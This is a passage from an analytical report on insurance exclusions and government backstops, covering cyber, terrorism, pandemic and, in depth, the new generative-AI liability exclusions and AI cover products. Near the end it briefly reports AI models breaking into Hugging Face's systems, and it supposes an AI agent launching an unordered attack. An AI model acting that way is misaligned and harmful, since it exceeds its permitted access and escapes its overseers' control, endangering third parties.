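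Lloyd's deadline did not bind insurers outside its market. In October 2021 the rating agency AM Best estimated that property insurers were still exposed to $12.5 billion of silent cyber losses, according to Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in ‘Silent Cyber’ Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021). A loss of that size would have lowered 18 of the 579 insurers AM Best tested by at least one level on its measure of financial strength. AM Best considered the potential loss small compared with natural disasters, but noted that insurers often had not included it in their prices.

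### Do underwriters dislike unknown odds?

Insurers may withdraw cover early because they dislike risks whose probability they cannot state, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers on the premiums they would set. All three groups were averse to ambiguity. They also seemed to start from the expected loss when setting premiums, and to worry about insolvency.

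A follow-up survey by the same researchers and a colleague, published in 1995, measured the effect. They wrote to 896 underwriters at 190 randomly chosen American insurers, and 171 replied. Each underwriter priced cover for a factory in an earthquake zone, a leaking underground storage tank or an unnamed risk. Some versions of the question gave an exact probability and loss, while others left one or both uncertain. When both were uncertain, underwriters asked on average for 1.43 to 1.77 times as much as when both were known.

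Later surveys reached similar results. In France, 78 actuaries charged more for ambiguous risks, and charged most when experts gave conflicting estimates instead of agreeing on a range. American insurers also charged more for conflicting estimates of flood and hurricane risk, but less for conflicting estimates of house fire risk. The experts who advised Congress about reactors in 1957 had also given conflicting estimates.

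These surveys used imaginary policies, and only about one underwriter in five answered the 1995 questionnaire. *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations*, a response to the 1993 paper, emphasises the organisation and institutions around the decision-maker. An underwriter at work has to satisfy a manager and a reinsurer, and may need a regulator's approval for the price.

A bigger difficulty is that the effect is too small to explain why insurers stop selling cover, though ambiguity may explain why they charge more. An insurer that adds 77% to a premium is still selling the policy, and most of the risks in the table had such a low or uncertain expected cost that insurers could have added much more. The nuclear pools' higher quotes, for example, were hundreds of times the average loss they might have expected from a major accident.

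### Accumulation and the problem of going first

Accumulation, the risk that one event will cause losses for many policyholders at once, explains refusals better than lack of experience does. In 1958 insurers had little experience of either reactors or hospital isotopes, but they excluded only reactors, where an accident could affect many policyholders. The year 2000 date fault could affect even more, because it threatened otherwise unrelated businesses at the same time.

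Reinsurers have the most to fear from accumulation, but that alone did not make them act on cyber risk. Moulder found in 2016 that reinsurers knew of the problem and were looking to address it in future contracts, but few of their existing contracts excluded it. In 1958 and 2001, by contrast, they had changed their treaties within months.

An insurer that excludes a peril before its competitors do may lose customers. In the late 1990s only some insurers used year 2000 exclusions, and FindLaw pointed out that a business might escape them by changing insurer. Sweeney's survey suggests that the same worry held back cyber exclusions, since insurers named brokers as an obstacle, and brokers can move clients to other insurers. Once most insurers have excluded a peril, the rest probably come under pressure to do the same, because they attract the businesses most exposed to it.

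When one body can move the whole market at once, no insurer has to exclude a risk before its competitors do. ISO filed its year 2000 exclusions in every state, and many states required insurers to apply the property exclusion as a term of approval. London property insurers had model cyber clauses from 2001, but without a common deadline they took nineteen years to deal with silent cyber cover. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the year 2000 fault also had its own deadline, unlike cyberattacks.

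### Did insurers relax the early exclusions?

Insurers have seldom deleted an early exclusion, and have more often sold some of the missing cover separately. The year 2000 exclusions are a good test because the danger had plainly passed within months. Missouri withdrew its guidance from October 2000, but ISO reissued the property exclusion in 2002. Insurers were still attaching that edition to policies two decades later, when few customers had any reason to ask for its removal.

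Cyber cover returned sooner because businesses wanted it and a specialist market already existed. By September 2020, nine months after the Lloyd's deadline, Liberty Specialty Markets (2020) was offering cargo owners a write-back for LMA5403, one of the new marine exclusions. BMS describes other products, including cyber policies that pay for physical damage if a property insurer has refused the claim. Some write-backs did not cover accidents or lost data, so they restored only part of what the exclusions had removed.

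Specialists disagreed about which cover needed restoring. BMS told its clients that LMA5403 excluded operational errors as well as attacks, while Liberty said that it expressly covered non-malicious events. Liberty's reading matches the wording of the clause, which preserves cover when nobody used the computer to inflict harm.

Selling the cover separately gives the insurer a premium for that one peril and a limit on what it can lose. The insurer can also count how many policies a single event might affect, which it could not do while the cover was silent. The date fault write-backs, with listed products and a $25,000 cap, worked similarly, as did the nuclear write-back for spills on a hospital's own premises. Such limits work well for perils that an insurer can divide into separate pieces, but much less well for a pandemic, which can close every insured business in the same week.

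## What replaced the cover that was withdrawn?

When insurers withdrew cover for a peril, policyholders ended up with one of four things.

| What replaced the cover | Perils | Who pays for the largest losses |
|---|---|---|
| An industry pool | Nuclear accidents in the United States | All reactor owners, up to a legal limit |
| A separate specialist market | War at sea and in the air, cyberattacks | Specialist insurers, up to each policy's limit |
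| A government backstop | Terrorism in the United States and Britain | The government, which may recover the money later |
| Little or nothing | War on land, pandemic closures | The policyholder, unless the government decides to help |

The categories overlap. Britain's terrorism scheme, for example, is an industry pool with a government guarantee behind it.

### Terrorism and the building trade

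Before September 11, 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary business policies without charging for it. The attacks cost them and their reinsurers more than $30 billion in claims. Reinsurers and then insurers excluded the risk within months, but state laws did not let insurers exclude it from workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work.

Lenders usually require owners of commercial buildings to insure them against all the main risks. Once policies excluded terrorism, some owners could not meet their loan terms, and developers struggled to borrow. According to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026), this put construction projects on hold. In September 2002 the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby, counted $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states that developers had delayed or cancelled.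 The rating agency Moody's downgraded about $4.5 billion of bonds backed by mortgages on large buildings.

The $15.5 billion figure came from a group that wanted federal help, and a recession had already reduced demand for offices, so some of those projects would probably have stalled anyway. Nobody has precisely measured the effect on the wider economy. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion in direct loss of life and property. They blame most of the total on fear that changed how consumers behaved, and say only that the retreat of insurance did not help.

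Investors do not seem to have expected much from the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). In a 2004 study, the economist Jeffrey Brown and three colleagues found that shares in construction, banking and property companies mostly fell on news of the events that led to the act. One explanation they offered was that investors had expected more generous government help after a future attack if there were no such law.

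### How the federal backstop works

President Bush signed the Act in November 2002. It cancelled existing terrorism exclusions for the attacks it covered and required commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) notes that customers do not have to buy this cover. About 78% of policyholders bought it in 2017, paying $3.65 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*.

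The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover only on the same terms as the rest of the policy. If a property policy excludes nuclear contamination, it can also exclude contamination from a terrorist's radioactive bomb. Warshawsky, who worked on the Act's first renewal as a Treasury official, argues in *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* that insurers should have to offer cover for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological terrorism in every type of policy under the Act.

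Suppose a truck bomb in a business district causes $20 billion of insured losses in 2026. Ten insurers lose $2 billion each, and each collected $4 billion in premiums the year before from the types of policy the Act covers.

| Step | Current rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury secretary must certify an act of terrorism, with insured losses above $5 million | The secretary certifies it |
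| Trigger | The government pays only if insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in the year | The losses are far above the trigger |
| Deductible | Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums | $800 million each, or $8 billion in total |
| Federal share | The government pays 80% of the rest, and the insurer pays 20% | The government pays $9.6 billion and insurers another $2.4 billion |
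| Cap | Nobody has to pay for insured losses above $100 billion in a year, once insurers have met their deductibles | The losses are below the cap |
| Recoupment | If insurers' own payments fall short of a market-wide figure, the government must recover 140% of what it paid to make up the shortfall | The government collects $13.4 billion |

The market-wide figure is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, and is more than $40 billion. Losses in the example are smaller than that, so the government must recover its whole payment through a surcharge on business policies, including those of customers who never bought terrorism cover. Insurers pay $10.4 billion, and the government makes $3.8 billion before interest. After a much larger attack, insurers' own payments might exceed the market-wide figure, and the Treasury could then choose whether to recover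 anything.

The backstop mainly helps insurers with too many policies in one place. If a $1 billion bombing cost ten insurers $100 million each, none would reach its deductible and the government would pay nothing. If one insurer bore the whole loss, the government would pay it $160 million. If an attack caused $150 billion of insured losses, policyholders would receive roughly two-thirds of what their policies promised.

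Congress has made insurers bear more of the risk over time. In 2003 the deductible was 7% and the government paid 90% of losses above it, so the government would have paid about $15.5 billion towards the same bombing.

### Will Congress renew it?

Congress designed the Act to last three years and has renewed it four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It now expires on December 31, 2027. No attack has triggered a payment.

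The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program by seven years, to the end of 2034 (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension on September 28 without opposition. The two bills differ, so one chamber must accept the other's version or they must agree on a compromise (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Insurers hope for a law by the end of 2026 because they are already negotiating policies that run into 2028. If this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing one, the next will have to start again.

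The House bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029. It would also require the Treasury secretary to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and normally decide within another 90, with an extension of up to a year from the date of the damage. Current law has no such deadline. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the Treasury never announced a decision, which left businesses unsure which policy terms applied. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*, published by an insurance agents' association, reports both House changes.

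Few members of Congress now oppose renewal. In 2014 House conservatives wanted to wind the scheme down, according to Reuters' *U.S. Senate votes to extend terrorism insurance backstop*. This year a milder committee amendment would have shortened the extension to five years and raised the trigger to $250 million, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, but the House bill kept the seven-year extension and left the trigger unchanged.

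Supporters argue that terrorism remains impossible to price. Hemenway quotes an insurers' lobbyist who says that terrorists look for weak points and adapt to defences, and that governments keep data on attempted attacks secret. Supporters also say the scheme costs taxpayers almost nothing. The Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, presumably because the government would recover more than it paid.

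The main objection to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act is that insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal protection it provides. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. A building owner or insurer who expects federal money has less reason to avoid a dangerous concentration of property. The Congressional Research Service report *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* notes that insurers' financial capacity has grown greatly since 2002, but that efforts to develop a private replacement have had little apparent success.

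Nobody knows how much cover would disappear without the Act. GAO concluded, partly from what insurers and the Treasury told it, that insurers would probably limit their cover or leave some markets. The only real test came when Congress let the Act lapse for about two weeks after December 31, 2014. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from the Office of Senator Mike Crapo, says that exclusions insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically and that terrorism cover became "effectively unavailable". BOMA International (2026), which lobbies for building owners, says that some borrowers went into technical default on their loans. Both were arguing for renewal, and a lapse that everyone expected Congress to fix is weak evidence of what would happen if the Act ended permanently.

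### Britain charges in advance

On April 10, 1992, the Irish Republican Army bombed the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London. The bomb killed three people and caused hundreds of millions of pounds of damage. Reinsurers then refused to cover terrorism in Britain from the start of 1993, and insurers warned that they would have to exclude it.

The government and the industry created Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its member insurers. Members collect terrorism premiums from customers and pass most of the money to Pool Re. After an attack, each member pays a fixed amount first, and Pool Re pays the rest from its accumulated premiums. If those run out, the Treasury lends Pool Re as much as it needs, whereas the American government's support is capped. Pool Re repays the loan from future premiums and pays the Treasury a fee for the promise to lend.

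Pool Re faced a large claim almost at once, when the IRA bombed Bishopsgate in April 1993, before Parliament had passed the law that backed it with public money. It has since paid more than £600 million in claims without borrowing from the Treasury, and has built up a fund of several billion pounds. It managed this partly because each IRA bomb, though it caused expensive damage, affected a limited area. Pool Re also learned from these claims what attacks cost, while the American scheme has never paid a claim.

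Pool Re originally required customers to insure all their property in Britain or none of it, so that they couldn't insure only their most exposed buildings. The American law lets businesses decline the cover in places where an attack is unlikely, so those who buy it are more likely to be targets. But Pool Re's customers pay in advance for a disaster that may never happen, while Americans would pay most of their share afterwards.

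Parliament has also widened what Pool Re can cover. After the 2017 attack at London Bridge and Borough Market, police cordons kept undamaged shops and restaurants closed for days, but their interruption insurance covered only losses caused by physical damage. A 2019 law let Pool Re reinsure interruption losses without physical damage. American restaurants that closed during the pandemic in 2020 faced the same physical damage requirement.

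### Why the pandemic backstops failed

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York proposed a Pandemic Risk Insurance Act modelled on the terrorism law. The government would have paid 95% of insurers' losses above a deductible of 5% of premiums, up to $750 billion a year. Retailers, corporate insurance buyers and the broker Marsh supported the idea. They argued that businesses would know in advance what help they would receive, and that insurers could pay claims faster than Congress could write a relief bill. Maloney reintroduced the bill in 2021, but neither chamber voted on it.

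Most insurers opposed it. One of their trade associations estimated that small businesses alone were losing between $255 billion and $431 billion a month, while American property and casualty insurers together had about $800 billion to pay claims of every kind. Even a 5% share of losses on that scale, on top of the deductible, could have ruined some insurers. They also objected that the size of the claims would depend on governments, which decide when businesses close and for how long.

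The main trade groups proposed that the government carry the whole risk and pay businesses up to 80% of certain costs for three months, with insurers only selling the cover. The insurer Chubb instead proposed that insurers carry a small share of the risk. Because the industry was divided and did not want the risks Maloney's bill would have given it, Congress had no agreed plan to vote for. The government had also already lent small businesses about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program and forgiven most of the loans.

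Direct relief also weakened the case for insurance because people buy less of it when they expect the government to help them anyway, which economists call "charity hazard." A restaurant owner who had just received a forgivable loan had little reason to pay premiums against the next pandemic. Supporters of insurance could reply that this was why the government should collect money in advance, but businesses would not have welcomed another bill in 2020.

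In June 2020, French insurers proposed a public-private scheme that would have paid part of a closed business's fixed costs. In December the finance ministry dropped the idea of compulsory cover because companies did not want another charge during a recession. Voluntary cover would have attracted mainly the businesses most likely to close. In Britain, a group led by the insurance executive Stephen Catlin proposed a "Pandemic Re", and the European Union's insurance regulator published options for a shared scheme in 2020 and 2021. Neither effort led to legislation.

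### Why some perils found a replacement

The loss of terrorism cover quickly became a problem for the economy because lenders required it. A bomb could destroy the office tower that secures a bank's loan, so the bank insists that the owner buy insurance. Aircraft leases have similar terms, which is why airlines needed government help so quickly in 2001. A pandemic leaves the building standing, and lenders had seldom required insurance against a closure order.

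Insurers also wanted a backstop for terrorism because they were still exposed to it. They could not exclude it from workers' compensation, and California had refused to approve the exclusion for other policies. Most American business policies already excluded viruses when Maloney proposed her bill, so insurers had little to gain from a law that brought the risk back. Courts later rejected most pandemic claims.

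Governments have usually helped replace withdrawn cover when they wanted the activity to continue. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and both Britain and the United States needed merchant ships to sail in wartime. This cannot explain the pandemic, when governments also wanted restaurants and shops to survive but chose to pay them directly instead of insuring them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief after a disaster, so they do better to collect contributions beforehand. The point about relief describes 2020 well, but voters and businesses had little interest in contributing beforehand.

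The size of the loss probably mattered most. A bomb destroys a few streets, and an insurer can count its policies there. By the trade association's estimates, the pandemic losses of American small businesses would have used up the terrorism scheme's $100 billion annual cap in less than two weeks. A legislature can set a higher cap, but the $750 billion in Maloney's bill would have lasted three months at most.

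Britain did adopt a backstop for COVID-19 where the loss was small enough to limit. In 2021 the government offered to reinsure about £800 million of costs for concerts, festivals and other live events. Organisers paid 5% of the insured sum, and the policy covered them only if a government ban forced them to cancel. It did not cover poor ticket sales or the cost of social distancing. The scheme closed in September 2022.

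## Which AI losses are insurers excluding now?

American insurers are removing AI losses from liability policies. Since January 2026 they have been able to attach three standard exclusions for generative AI, written by ISO, Verisk's drafting body, and some insurers have written broader ones. They have filed AI exclusions in every state except Minnesota, but a filing only permits an insurer to use the exclusion. None of the published wording singles out catastrophes. Most of the lawsuits that worry insurers are ordinary disputes, such as those over copyright, privacy and what companies tell their shareholders.

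### The three standard exclusions

A commercial general liability (CGL) policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, some invasions of privacy, and copying someone's copyrighted work in an advertisement. PropertyCasualty360 reprints the three endorsements. Each removes different cover for harm arising out of generative AI.

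| Form | What it removes | Example of a claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Coverage A and Coverage B | A customer is hurt after following a chatbot's wrong instructions |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies that cover only products and finished work | A roof leaks because of a mistake in an AI-generated design |

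All three define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data that can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. Verisk based this on definitions from government sources and the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents. The definition seems meant to leave out AI that only sorts or predicts, but the word "responses" makes that boundary uncertain.

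The forms don't require the AI to be the main cause of the harm. A builder might use AI for only one estimate or design decision. If that estimate or decision contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, an insurance researcher explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). But the AI must have some link to the harm, and it would have none if a passer-by tripped over a cable at the site. How close the link must be depends on the state, and Texas courts accept a looser one than California courts do.

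The endorsements are optional, so an insurer can attach CG 40 47 to a software company's policy but not to a bakery's. The sentence about cyber means, which ISO added to its war exclusion in the same round of changes, is not optional.

The explanation for the new forms resembles the one ISO gave for its virus exclusion in 2006. PropertyCasualty360's analysis describes generative AI as a risk that insurers did not consider when they wrote the standard policy, and the endorsements as only clarifying what insurers intended. It also concludes that adding an endorsement will generally reduce cover, because the policy did not specifically exclude AI before. A business with an older policy could cite that conclusion to support a claim, much as restaurants cited ISO's virus filing.

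### Broader wording from individual insurers

The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for three specialist kinds of liability policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Directors and officers (D&O) policies cover claims against a company's leaders, errors and omissions (E&O) policies cover mistakes in professional services, and fiduciary policies cover claims over the management of employee benefit plans.

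Berkley's wording bars claims over the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". It is not limited to generative AI, so it could apply to a system that scores loan applications. It also excludes claims over failing to identify content that somebody else made with AI, so a financial adviser who relied on another firm's AI-written research could lose cover.

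The word "alleged" matters because American liability insurers usually have to pay for a policyholder's defence based on what the lawsuit alleges, even if the allegation is false. CSIS notes that Berkley's wording lets the insurer invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely asserts, however weakly, that AI was involved. A company that had never used AI could then have to pay its own lawyers to prove that it hadn't.

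Other insurers have chosen narrower terms. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes a professional liability exclusion from Hamilton Select that applies only to generative AI used "by the insured". Philadelphia Insurance drafted one for technology companies that removes cover for content they create for others with generative AI. In one of the article's examples, an AI note-taker invents a detail in a patient's record, the doctor misses the mistake and the patient dies. The article describes this as an ordinary malpractice claim that the doctor's insurer should pay. An insurer using Hamilton's exclusion could refuse, because it extends to claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

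In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase over time, but it has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

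Some insurers cap payouts for AI losses instead of excluding them. CSIS describes cyber and errors-and-omissions policies that cover AI losses only up to a small fraction of the policy's full limit. For example, a business with a $10 million policy might have only $500,000 of cover for a claim involving AI.

### Permission to use an exclusion is not use

The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* (April 23, 2026) reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that the insurers included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most requests. The 80% figure is a share of requests, so it doesn't measure how many policies contain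 an exclusion.

Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurance filings, found a lower approval rate. It examined more than 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Regulators had approved just over 41% of the AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Both approval rates could be right if most of the remaining filings were still waiting for a decision or came from states that do not require approval. When regulators did object, they often did so because the wording was too broad or did not define generative AI properly.

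CSIS also states that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, but does not name the report that number comes from. The number is plausible, given how many filings others have counted. Trades Coverage, an insurance agency and marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state filing records up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Its count leaves out insurers that do not have to file their forms, so the total number of exclusions is probably higher.

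Filing records don't show how many policies carry an exclusion. An insurance group that filed one exclusion for five subsidiaries in 49 states could create 245 records without adding it to a single policy. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the 2,369 records for its headline claim. The claim may be true, but the filings don't establish it.

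Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". An insurer may file early because some states take longer than others to approve a form, then attach it only to the customers it considers riskiest. Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance and stood to gain from wide use of the ISO exclusions, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

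Some exclusions are certainly in use. Before ISO's forms took effect, Big “I” reported that some surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks and generally do not need state approval for their wording, had already introduced AI exclusions. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned insurance brokers that exclusions were spreading through CGL and E&O policies and that most of their clients had not checked.

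About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers have filed are for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of an underlying policy. Suppose a business has $1 million of general liability cover and a $10 million umbrella policy. If only the umbrella policy excludes AI, the business still has cover for small AI claims but loses $10 million of its $11 million in cover for a large one. Insuraviews expects insurers that sell the underlying policies to add AI exclusions too, as primary insurers followed reinsurers in excluding terrorism after September 11.

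### Why insurers want the exclusions

Insurers most often say they exclude AI because they cannot price its risks. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market and found that most answers rested on opinion instead of data. Insurers often don't know which customers use AI or how, and the association noted that underwriters collected little information about this.

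Past losses do not help insurers much in pricing AI cover because their sizes vary so widely. CSIS compares a CAD 812 award over Air Canada's chatbot with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An underwriter pricing a shop's chatbot learns little from a lawsuit about how a company trained its models. Insurers would do better to group claims by use, as they already do for other kinds of business risk.

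American lawsuits over AI have also increased, by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and by 137% in the last of those years, according to figures that Testudo compiled and the insurance broker Gallagher published. Large percentage increases are easier from a small base, and both companies have an interest in selling insurance, but the growth explains why AIG expects more claims.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon gave a different reason to the Financial Times in November 2025. He said insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". If 10,000 insured businesses used the same model, and the same fault led to a $1 million claim against each, insurers would owe $10 billion, far more than the Anthropic settlement. Each claim would look like an ordinary accident to the insurer that received it.

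CSIS argues that AI failures are more likely than cyberattacks to hit many companies at once, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to everyone with the same software. That contrast is too strong. NotPetya spread around the world from one supplier's software, and CSIS itself compares a failure of a widely used AI model to the 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike. Insurers have therefore seen a smaller version of the problem, but AI adds a new set of shared suppliers, and insurers do not know which customers depend on each one.

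This fear of simultaneous losses seems to have influenced the wording less than the difficulty of pricing the risks did. Kalinich is a broker rather than an insurer, and the reason AIG gave regulators was that it expected more claims, not that they would arrive together. Lam emphasised new and unfamiliar risks, saying that insurers needed to know what they were accepting in return for a premium and that without exclusions they might refuse some customers altogether.

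Insurers have commercial reasons not to use the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, since almost every business now uses AI. She expected some insurers to charge an extra premium instead. The same worry made insurers slower to exclude cyber losses from property policies.

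### The exclusions target everyday claims

These exclusions apply regardless of the size of the loss or how many people or policyholders one event affects, so none is aimed specifically at catastrophe. CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B, so a business with that exclusion would lose cover for a single libel by its chatbot but would still have cover if the chatbot's bad advice injured hundreds of people.

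The lawsuits that insurers and their advisers cite are mostly commercial disputes. In Gallagher's study, patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy, misuse of personal data and similar harms 10.2%. McMullin also lists discrimination, consumer protection and shareholder claims. She expects the first court cases over AI exclusions to concern D&O and E&O policies, but in July she knew of no leading case on how judges would read the wording.

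General liability insurers would not have paid many of these claims anyway. The standard CGL policy excludes patent infringement, and it covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's advertisements. It therefore probably never covered an author's lawsuit against a company for training a model on their books. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used deepfakes of its executives, but theft from the policyholder falls under crime insurance.

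A widely reproduced table of AI insurance gaps makes insurers' retreat from AI look larger than it is. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of policy, using earlier work by Aon. CSIS reports that 90 of the 112 combinations were "excluded". But most policies cover only one part of a business's risks, so a similar table for fire or theft would also show mostly gaps. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), ordinary policies without an AI exclusion may still cover many AI losses. For example, employment practices insurance may pay for discrimination by a hiring tool, and cyber or property insurance may pay when a logistics platform fails.

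CG 40 47 and Berkley's exclusion were not written for catastrophes, but both are broad enough to remove cover for some. Unlike the 1958 nuclear exclusion, which treated reactors and hospital isotopes differently, the AI wording excludes losses from a shop's chatbot along with losses from a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. The three ISO forms also apply only to liability insurance, whereas the war, nuclear and virus exclusions applied to property insurance as well. None of the ISO forms would remove property cover from a business whose own factory burns down because of an AI system.

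ISO is also working on exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Verisk confirmed this on July 10, 2026, according to CSIS. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Insurers that sell AI cover

Some insurers sell affirmative cover for AI. CSIS describes the main products, and Big “I” gives more detail on Testudo's.

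| Seller | What it covers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system that performs worse than agreed | The insurer and customer choose a target, such as an error rate, in advance |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer, backed by the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI risks of companies such as ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices | Up to $50 million per customer |
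| Testudo | Claims by others over generative AI, including injury, property damage, libel and copyright | Covers claims made during the policy period, but not against companies that build or customise models |
| CFC | AI losses under seven of its existing product lines | Express wording added in June 2026 |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or run their own generative models |

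Munich Re's AI insurance, on sale since 2018, differs from liability insurance in that it can pay without anyone suing. For example, it can pay if a lender's AI screening tool is supposed to make mistakes in no more than 2% of cases but makes them in 5%. Munich Re can price this because it tests the tool first, as it did for one that screens mortgages. Testing and pricing are harder when a business subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot, because neither the business nor the insurer can inspect the model.

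The restrictions leave gaps between the products. AXA XL's endorsement excludes businesses that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Testudo wants those businesses but turns away companies that adapt a model to build their own product. Trades Coverage found no insurer with state-regulated policy forms that sells contractors a separate AI liability policy. By contrast, businesses could already buy cyber insurance when ISO removed cyber risks from the standard liability policy.

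There seems to be enough demand for insurers to sell AI cover. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed it, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But respondents did not have to commit to paying more, and an extra 10% might not be enough for insurers that cannot estimate their losses. Insuraviews expects insurers to start restoring cover, through write-backs, for customers who disclose their use of AI and let others audit it.

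The largest limit in the table is $50 million, while the nuclear pools' original $60 million would be worth more than $660 million today. AI developers can sometimes arrange more. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Aon had arranged up to $300 million of cover for OpenAI's AI risks. Kalinich said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for such companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns and funds to cover its own risks. A captive can spread the cost of a claim over several years, but the company still pays with its own money unless the captive buys reinsurance.

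Businesses that lose their AI cover can recover little from the companies that supply the models. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The main suppliers promise to protect customers from intellectual property claims, but not from claims over injuries or libel. If a restaurant pays OpenAI $6,000 a year for a chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice about an allergy, it could recover at most $6,000 from OpenAI. The restaurant's insurer could refuse to pay anything if its liability policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion.

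## Would existing exclusions already apply to an AI catastrophe?

Policies with no AI exclusion still exclude war, nuclear accidents and disease. These exclusions depend on what did the damage, such as a virus or radiation, or on who was behind it, so AI's involvement makes little difference to most of them. Ordinary property policies would therefore pay for very little after an epidemic or a reactor accident, even if AI had caused it. Existing exclusions would protect insurers much less if an AI agent launched an attack that nobody had ordered, or if a model used by thousands of companies failed. In those cases, cover would depend mainly on what a cyber policy counts as an insured event.

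Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), writing for the law firm Hunton, argue that older policies cover kinds of harm, such as injuries or data breaches, whatever the specific cause. Much of insurers' exposure to AI may therefore be in policies that neither include nor exclude it explicitly. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies. The estimate comes from AIUC, which sells AI cover and gains if businesses doubt their existing policies.

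The table assumes an American business with standard property and liability policies, and a cyber policy that follows the Lloyd's rules on state-backed attacks.

| Event | Property policy | Liability policy | Cyber policy | Exclusion the insurer would cite | What the insurer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic from a pathogen designed with AI help | Rarely pays | May pay for a company sued over the pathogen | Does not pay | Virus or communicable disease | A microorganism caused the loss |
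| Reactor accident caused by an AI control error | Pays only for fire damage | The reactor's pool policy pays instead | Does not pay for contamination | Nuclear | Radiation or contamination caused the loss |
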